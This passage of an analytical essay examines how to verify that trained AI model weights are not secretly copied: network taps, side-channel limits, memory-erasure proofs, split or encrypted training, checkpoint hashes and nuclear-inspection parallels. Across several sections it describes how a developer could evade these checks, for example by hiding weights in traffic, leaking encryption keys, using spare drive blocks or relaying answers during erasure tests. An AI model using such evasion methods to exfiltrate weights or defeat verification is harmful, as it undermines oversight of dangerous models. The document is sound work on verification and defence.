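Suppose a developer hides the 0.5 TB version of the model in 500 TB of outgoing traffic, so p is 0.1%. Checking 3,000 samples gives a 95% chance of catching it, assuming every check recognises false data. If the site sends out 5,000 TB, the same number of checks gives only a 26% chance. Limiting outgoing data therefore makes sampling more effective. If only 2 GB can leave during the whole run, a complete copy does not fit, and the verifier can use its samples to look for smaller leaks.

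Training is harder to monitor than running a finished model, because the machines exchange so much data. Cankaya suggests either drawing the boundary around the whole training cluster or sampling traffic on the very fast links inside it. The example cluster has only 128 machines, so one boundary could enclose all of them, along with the storage and rollout machines. A run spread across several buildings would need taps on the links between buildings.

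#### The walls matter as much as the cables

Taps don't help if somebody carries a drive out of the building. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the taps' cabling, who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch. Inspectors would also check randomly chosen equipment. Broken drives, which are common in a training cluster, would need to stay inside or be destroyed under supervision.

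Data can also leave without a cable, for example through radio signals or small changes in power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) warns that taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. That is good enough for weights, because at 1,000 bits per second, 1.3 GB would leak in 120 days, about 0.3% of the 0.5 TB version.

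A slow outgoing link does not protect encryption keys, because a 256-bit key would leak in about a quarter of a second at that rate. If the developer keeps an encrypted backup of the model outside the building and the key inside, leaking the key leaks the model. A site that relies on slow outgoing links should therefore keep its encrypted backups inside as well, or hold their keys somewhere the training machines cannot reach.

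Checking the traffic creates a similar problem, because rerunning the computation requires the weights. The sealed room then holds another plaintext copy, and some of the computers in it belong to the verifier. A developer would worry that the other side might steal the weights, and Cankaya says that even a few bits leaking from the room could matter.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without showing the weights, could eventually remove the need for the room. Cankaya cites a system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on one A100 accelerator to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The ordinary calculation should take less than half a second, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long. That might be bearable for a small sample but not for a whole training run. The proofs would help with checking traffic,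 but the developer would still have the plaintext weights and could copy them.

#### Closing the site

When the training run ends, the machines still contain weights. Cankaya describes a way to check that a machine has erased its memory. The verifier fills all of it with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces under a strict time limit. A machine that has kept a hidden file doesn't have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere takes longer. The procedure should take tens of minutes for a machine's memory and hours for its drives. Experiments are at an early stage, and the test covers only devices that the verifier knows about.

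If all this worked from before day 7.5 of the example run until the last plaintext copy was gone, the verifier would have good evidence that no useful copy had left the building. This evidence would be much stronger than a promise and would not require trusting NVIDIA or Huawei. It would not cover weights that left before the monitoring started, or a second training run somewhere else.

Nobody has built the complete system yet. Cankaya wants to assemble it mainly from existing parts within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware. But a tap that meets the security requirements still needs engineering and testing, and it is unclear what should happen when the two sides' devices disagree. Guarded buildings and slow links are much more familiar, so a verifier could start with those and add the sampling later.

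### Splitting the model between organisations

Another approach is to prevent anyone from holding a complete plaintext copy of the weights. Spreading the training over several companies does not guarantee this. Each cluster that ran Cursor's model rebuilt the whole model, so the arrangement increased the number of complete copies.

The parties have to divide the model itself. Suppose four organisations each hold a quarter of the example model's layers. The first runs a batch of text through its layers and passes the intermediate results to the second, and so on. The fourth computes the loss, gradients pass back along the chain, and each organisation updates only its own 0.5 TB of weights. After training, each encrypts its quarter for the approved chips, so the complete model first exists inside the hardware lock.

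The cost looks manageable. Suppose a step processes 4 million tokens in 60 seconds, and each token needs 8,192 two-byte numbers wherever one organisation hands over to the next:

4,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 66 GB per step

That is about 8.7 gigabits per second in each direction, which just fits on a 10-gigabit link. Larger models or more tokens per second would need faster links. Some accelerators also sit idle while they wait for the first batch to reach them or for the last one to finish. With p organisations and m small batches per step, the idle share is:

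(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With four organisations and 32 batches, the idle share is 3/35, or about 9%, so the 90-day run would take about 98 days if the transfers caused no further delay. This estimate assumes a well-run system. In practice, a failure at any of the four sites would stop the other three.

Splitting the model is weaker on security, because each organisation can copy its own quarter and the four together can assemble the whole model. If all four answer to the same government, the split gives a rival state little assurance. The rival could hold one of the quarters itself, but the developer would then be giving it a quarter of the model.

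Three of the organisations might be able to rebuild a working model without the fourth by keeping their own layers fixed and training replacements for the missing ones, probably for much less than the original run cost. The organisations on either side of the missing layers also have records of those layers' inputs and outputs, which would help train the replacements.

Splitting the model between sites also conflicts with strict limits on outgoing data. Each organisation would send its neighbour 66 GB a minute, more than RAND would let an isolated network release in a month. A verifier would have to choose between the two methods, or put all four organisations' machines in one guarded building.

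### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Secure multiparty computation gives no one a readable part of the model. The parties split every weight into random-looking shares that reveal nothing about the weight until all of them are added together. With two parties and numbers that wrap around at 10,000, a weight of 7 could become 6,351 and 3,656, which add up to 10,007 and wrap around to 7.

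Each party can add numbers by adding its own shares. Multiplication is harder. To multiply a weight w by an input x, the parties start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. They reveal the differences d = w − a and e = x − b, which look random because a and b are random. Each party can then compute its share of the answer:

w × x = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

This is almost ideal for an agreement between states. The developer and the verifier could each hold one set of shares, and neither could read or copy the model without the other. After training, they could send their shares to the approved chips, which would combine them inside the lock.

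The difficulty is the amount of data these systems must send. They often use 8-byte numbers, so revealing the disguised weights once per step requires each party to send 8 TB per step. Over a 10-gigabit link, this takes 6,400 seconds, compared with 60 seconds for an ordinary step, and the 90-day run would last at least 26 years. Over a 400-gigabit link, sending the weights alone would take 160 seconds per step, or 240 days for the run.

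Both estimates are too low because they leave out the work of producing the random numbers and the inputs, which at 4 million tokens would add about 262 GB for every layer. Operations other than addition and multiplication, such as comparing two numbers, need many more exchanges. Researchers have mostly used the technique to run existing language models far smaller than the example, and training one with a trillion parameters is well out of reach.

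Homomorphic encryption needs less communication because one party can do all the calculations on encrypted numbers while another holds the key. But each encrypted number is far larger than the original, and every multiplication adds noise that the computer must eventually clear with a slow refresh operation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered homomorphic encryption too immature even for running large models.

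On ordinary hardware, calculations under homomorphic encryption commonly take thousands of times as long as unencrypted ones, or more. A 1,000-fold slowdown would extend the example run from 90 days to about 246 years. The run would finish within a year only if the slowdown were about fourfold or less.

Homomorphic encryption would still require trusting somebody with the key. Engineers need to see the loss during training, so the key holder has to decrypt some results and make sure that none of them contains weights. Several parties could share the key, but together they could still decrypt the whole model.

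| Method | What one party can read | Estimated length of the 90-day run | Who could still make a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers split among four organisations | A quarter of the weights | About 98 days | All four together, or three that retrain the missing layers |
| Secure multiparty computation between two parties | No weights | At least 240 days at 400 gigabits per second, or 26 years at 10 | Both together |
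| Homomorphic encryption | No weights without the key | About 246 years at a slowdown of 1,000 | Whoever controls the key and can get the encrypted weights |

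## Dealing with models already trained in plaintext

Enclaves, guarded buildings and split training must be in place before the weights are worth copying, so they come too late for models already trained in plaintext. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Once other states know that a model exists, its developer may be unable to prove that no copies remain, even if none do. A developer can also extract weights from its own secure hardware far more easily than an outsider can.

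The developer can still reduce the doubt. Suppose the example run took place on ordinary machines and the developer joins an agreement on day 300, six months after locking the finished model.

### Reconstructing the model's history

The developer starts by declaring every copy it has made or given away, with each copy's location, holder, and dates of creation and deletion. The 13 kinds of copy in the example run's inventory could serve as a checklist. Cloud companies, outside evaluators and any firm that ran rollouts should submit their own lists without seeing the developer's. If a storage company lists a backup that the developer didn't, inspectors can investigate why. Comparing lists won't help inspectors find a copy that the developer made on its own drive and told nobody about.

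Inspectors then compare the declaration with records from the time. Storage logs can show which account read a checkpoint, access logs can show who was using that account, and network logs can show how much data left and where it went. If an account with no tests to run read all 2 TB on day 95, someone should be able to explain why.

Companies delete old logs. If this developer keeps them for 180 days, the logs available on day 300 begin on day 120, the last day of testing, and no logs remain from the training run. The developer has also had months to edit the remaining logs. Records that other companies hold, such as a cloud provider's bills for outgoing data, are better evidence.

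Purchase records help too, because inspectors can count drives but not files. Suppose the developer bought 10,000 drives and can produce 9,990 of them, working or shredded. Any one of the other ten could hold the whole model. But an honest data centre might well lose track of ten drives, so the missing drives alone are weak evidence of a hidden copy.

Interviews can uncover copies that never passed through a logged system. Inspectors would probably learn most from storage administrators, repair technicians and researchers who have since left. They should question these witnesses separately and ask about particular events, such as where the team found a working checkpoint after a crash on day 50. Interviews will miss a copy that one or two loyal employees made without telling anyone. In a state project, witnesses may also be too afraid of their own government to talk.

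Next, the developer erases the known devices that no longer need to hold weights. This removes any forgotten copies on those devices, but not copies on undeclared drives.

Last, the two sides agree on a date when custody begins. From then on, seals, cameras and network taps cover the declared copies, so inspectors can say with some confidence what has happened to them. Barnett recommends continued surveillance of any developer with a dangerous model, but warns that the weights may have leaked before the surveillance began. The custody date should follow its announcement as closely as possible, because a dishonest developer could use the time between them to make undeclared copies, and copying takes only 27 minutes.

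### Proof of secure erasure

Watching an engineer type a delete command proves little, because altered software can display a success message without deleting anything. A better test, which Cankaya suggests for closing a site, is to fill the whole memory with random data and check that the machine can return it. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed this test for small devices such as sensors.

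For example, a device might have eight memory slots that each hold one digit, with a secret stored in two of them. The verifier sends eight random digits and then asks the device to return all eight. A device that has overwritten everything can do so. One that kept the secret had room for only six of the new digits, so it has to guess the other two and will be right one time in 100. Compression doesn't help, because random digits have no pattern to exploit.

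Now suppose the device has ten slots but the verifier believes it has eight. The device can store all eight random digits, keep the secret in the other two slots, and pass every time. A device with only eight slots can also keep the secret and pass if a second device stores two of the random digits and returns them when needed. The test shows only that a device has no room left for anything else, so the verifier has to know that the device exists and how much room it had. Perito and Tsudik assume a fixed memory size, unaltered hardware and no outside help during the test.

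*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) deals with distant helpers by timing each answer. In one version, the verifier sends a short seed, and the device uses it to calculate the data that fills its memory. The calculation is designed so that recomputing a missing piece takes longer than the time limit.

The verifier does not have to request everything. A machine with 15 TB of storage that secretly keeps the 0.56 TB compressed version of the example model is missing 3.7% of the filling. The chance that 200 random requests all avoid the missing part is:

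(1 − 0.037)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05%

#### Tests on AI hardware

Most of the evidence comes from small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) found that existing erasure methods are feasible on cheap connected devices, though slow devices may need several seconds, and that no method is best in every setting.

For AI machines, Cankaya's working paper cites early experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design. The company's *Memory Wipes* describes a trial on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer with 2 GB of memory. The trial wiped more than 1,900 MB of that memory and all of an attached drive. The company also measured speeds on a server with H200 accelerators and scaled them up to estimate that wiping the memory of one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. This estimate replaces an earlier one that left out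 part of the security requirement. Nobody has yet wiped a GB200 tray this way.

The device spends much of the time computing values that it then discards because they would be too easy to recompute. In one calculation for 130 GiB of memory, the processor had to compute about 2,000 times as many values as it stored, which would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller chunks greatly reduced this.

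Drives are much slower to fill. Amodo Design filled a 1 TB drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second, but the speed fell sharply after about 12 GiB, and filling the drive took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, 15 TB takes about 24 hours. All the devices have to be full at the same moment, because otherwise the developer could move a hidden file from one to the next. The whole example cluster would therefore stop for a day, losing 1,024 accelerator-days, or about 1% of the training run.

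Even a successful wipe leaves some memory unwiped, because the wiping program itself takes up memory. Amodo Design hopes to keep the unwiped memory below 1 GiB. If that applies to each of the example cluster's 128 machines, the total is up to 137 GB, about a quarter of the size of the compressed model.

Timing is a more serious problem. Amodo Design assumed a time limit of one millisecond, short enough to stop a machine from recalculating missing values. But Cankaya notes that one server can read another's memory in one or two microseconds, so a neighbouring machine could supply the answer hundreds of times within that limit. Inspectors would have to disconnect the machines from everything outside the test or measure the delay from very close by. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

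Solid-state drives also contain spare blocks that the computer cannot normally address. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that the most reliable way to confirm a deletion is to read every physical block, which takes too much time and money to be practical. If a drive holds 7% of its capacity in reserve, 15 TB of drives have about 1 TB of hidden space, more than enough for the compressed model. Using that space would probably require altered drive software, which a state could manage. Shredding the old drives is simpler and avoids both this problem and the 24-hour wait. New drives cost little compared with the accelerators.

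### What checkpoint hashes add

Recorded hashes help inspectors check whether the declared history is consistent. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and gives inspectors hashes of it. Inspectors match the snapshots to the transcript, and the two sides then check securely that retraining from the transcript would produce those weights. In the example run, repeating one day of training would take 1,024 accelerator-days.

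For a model that already exists, no chip saved any snapshots, so the transcript relies on whatever the developer kept. Even so, a false history would be hard to invent, because training from each checkpoint has to lead to the next one. If the developer has a checkpoint for every day except days 61 to 65, inspectors know to ask about those five days. And if an exact copy of a checkpoint turns up on a black market years later, its hash shows which day it comes from, which narrows down who could have taken it.

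Cankaya proposes that developers register hashes of all their checkpoints with at least one independent body, both during and after training. This would prevent a developer from quietly changing its list later, but the developer could still omit a checkpoint from the start, and for an old model there may be no evidence of the omission.

Hashes show which weights existed but not how many copies were made. Shavit accepts this limit because the proposal is meant to catch forbidden training runs, and treats the spread of finished models, whose weights people may copy "undetectably", as a separate problem.

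### First declarations in South Africa and North Korea

Nuclear inspectors face this difficulty too. A country that accepts full safeguards must declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA judges whether the declaration is correct (the listed material is as described) and complete (nothing is missing). In an interview published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, the inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that the agency began to discuss completeness after Iraq and North Korea because "correctness is not good enough".

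South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991. Member states then asked the IAEA to verify that the country's nuclear inventory was complete, according to the agency's *Report on the Completeness of the Inventory of South Africa's Nuclear Installations*. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), an article by three of the agency's staff, describes the work. Inspectors spent months comparing old operating records with accounting records and analysing the material itself. They needed extensive help from the South African authorities to get into closed plants and see historical records.

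In March 1993, as von Baeckmann and colleagues recount, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had a programme to build seven nuclear devices and had since destroyed it. The IAEA added weapons experts to its team and widened the investigation. Perricos says that South Africa had melted the bomb material into ingots and presented them as part of its initial inventory. It had declared the metal without explaining what it had been for. A developer could similarly declare a checkpoint but leave out the experiments that used it.

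North Korea was less cooperative. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated it had done so several times. It then refused access to two sites that probably held waste from the earlier work, and the IAEA never established how much plutonium it had made.

In both countries inspectors had physical material to work with. Enriching uranium, for example, divides it into a product with a lot of uranium-235 and waste with very little, and the amounts have to balance:

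feed = product + waste

feed × 0.711% = product × 90% + waste × 0.3%

With these percentages, 21.8 tonnes of natural uranium produce 100 kg of weapons-grade material. If a country has used that much uranium and declares 80 kg, inspectors know that about 20 kg is missing, even if they don't know where it is.

Model weights have no such balance, because copying them consumes nothing. The nearest equivalent is to add up computing time, as with training certificates. Unexplained hours may indicate an undeclared model, but making a second copy of a declared model takes almost no computing time.

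South Africa also had more reason to cooperate than North Korea, because it had given up its weapons and stood to gain from being believed. A state that still wants to use its best model has less reason to open its records, so inspectors should expect a level of cooperation closer to North Korea's.

### How long an old copy matters

If inspectors cannot rule out a hidden copy, they will want to know how long it would stay valuable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) offers a useful measure, at least of its value to a thief. It takes the score of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and finds when a publicly available closed model first did as well. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

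Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and a hidden copy could come from one of those.

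A copy of a leading model may give its holder an advantage over public models for three to ten months. But that estimate assumes that companies keep training better models and publishing the weights. If an agreement stopped them, public models would no longer catch up, and a hidden copy would keep its lead for as long as the agreement lasted.

The copy's other advantage is the training time it saves, which shrinks as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Repeating the example run in secret on 256 accelerators takes 360 days at first. A year later it would take:

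360 / 3 = 120 days

360 / 60 = 6 days

The verifier considered earlier would not accept a head start of more than 30 days. The old copy's head start drops below 30 days after about two years and three months at the slow rate, and after about seven months at the fast rate. Here too, an agreement could preserve the copy's value, because Barnett's plan would restrict the research that makes training cheaper.

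The copy's capabilities never decline. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Someone who keeps such a model can still use that skill in five years, though perhaps against better software. Help with making a biological weapon would go out of date even more slowly, since nobody can patch the human body as they can software. For dangers of this kind, it matters little whether the model is three months or three years behind the best models.

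### Exempt, assume a copy, or train a successor

An agreement could exempt models that developers finished before a certain date. Barnett's plan is similar. It would let people keep running existing models, on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous, and focus on preventing the training of dangerous ones. An exemption is easy to implement, and honest developers wouldn't have to prove something they cannot prove.

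The assumption may not hold for every model, though. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if somebody could modify it into a dangerous one, and Cursor's results with Kimi K2.5 show how much capability additional training can add. Before exempting a model, the parties should test what it can do after more training. They should also choose a cut-off date that has already passed, because a future date would encourage developers to rush to train their next model before it.

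Under the opposite policy, the verifier treats old models as uncontrolled, assuming that a hidden copy exists and watching the hardware that could run it. This is the only one of the three policies that addresses copies someone already holds, but it is very demanding. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on a few, so inspectors would have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones, which may be prohibitively difficult. The policy also treats a developer that destroyed every spare copy the same as one that kept several, so neither has much reason to help inspectors.

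The remaining option is to train a successor under protection and apply the strict rules to the successor. Training it in enclaves would take at least 102 to 114 days instead of 90 for a run like the example, according to the earlier estimate from one-machine tests. The successor should start from random weights, not from an old base model that somebody may have copied. This approach suits rivals who mainly fear falling behind, because a better successor makes the old copy less of an advantage. It does not help if the old model is already dangerous, and an agreement to stop training more capable models would rule it out.

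A sensible agreement would probably use all three, depending on what each model can do. Controlling a model achieves little if anyone can download an equally good one. In December 2026, that applies to roughly any model no better than the leading public models of early September. Exempting those models would free inspectors to watch for hidden copies of the few old models whose abilities are dangerous in themselves. For models in between, developers could train protected successors, and the verifier could relax its checks on each old model as its successor, or a public model, overtook it.
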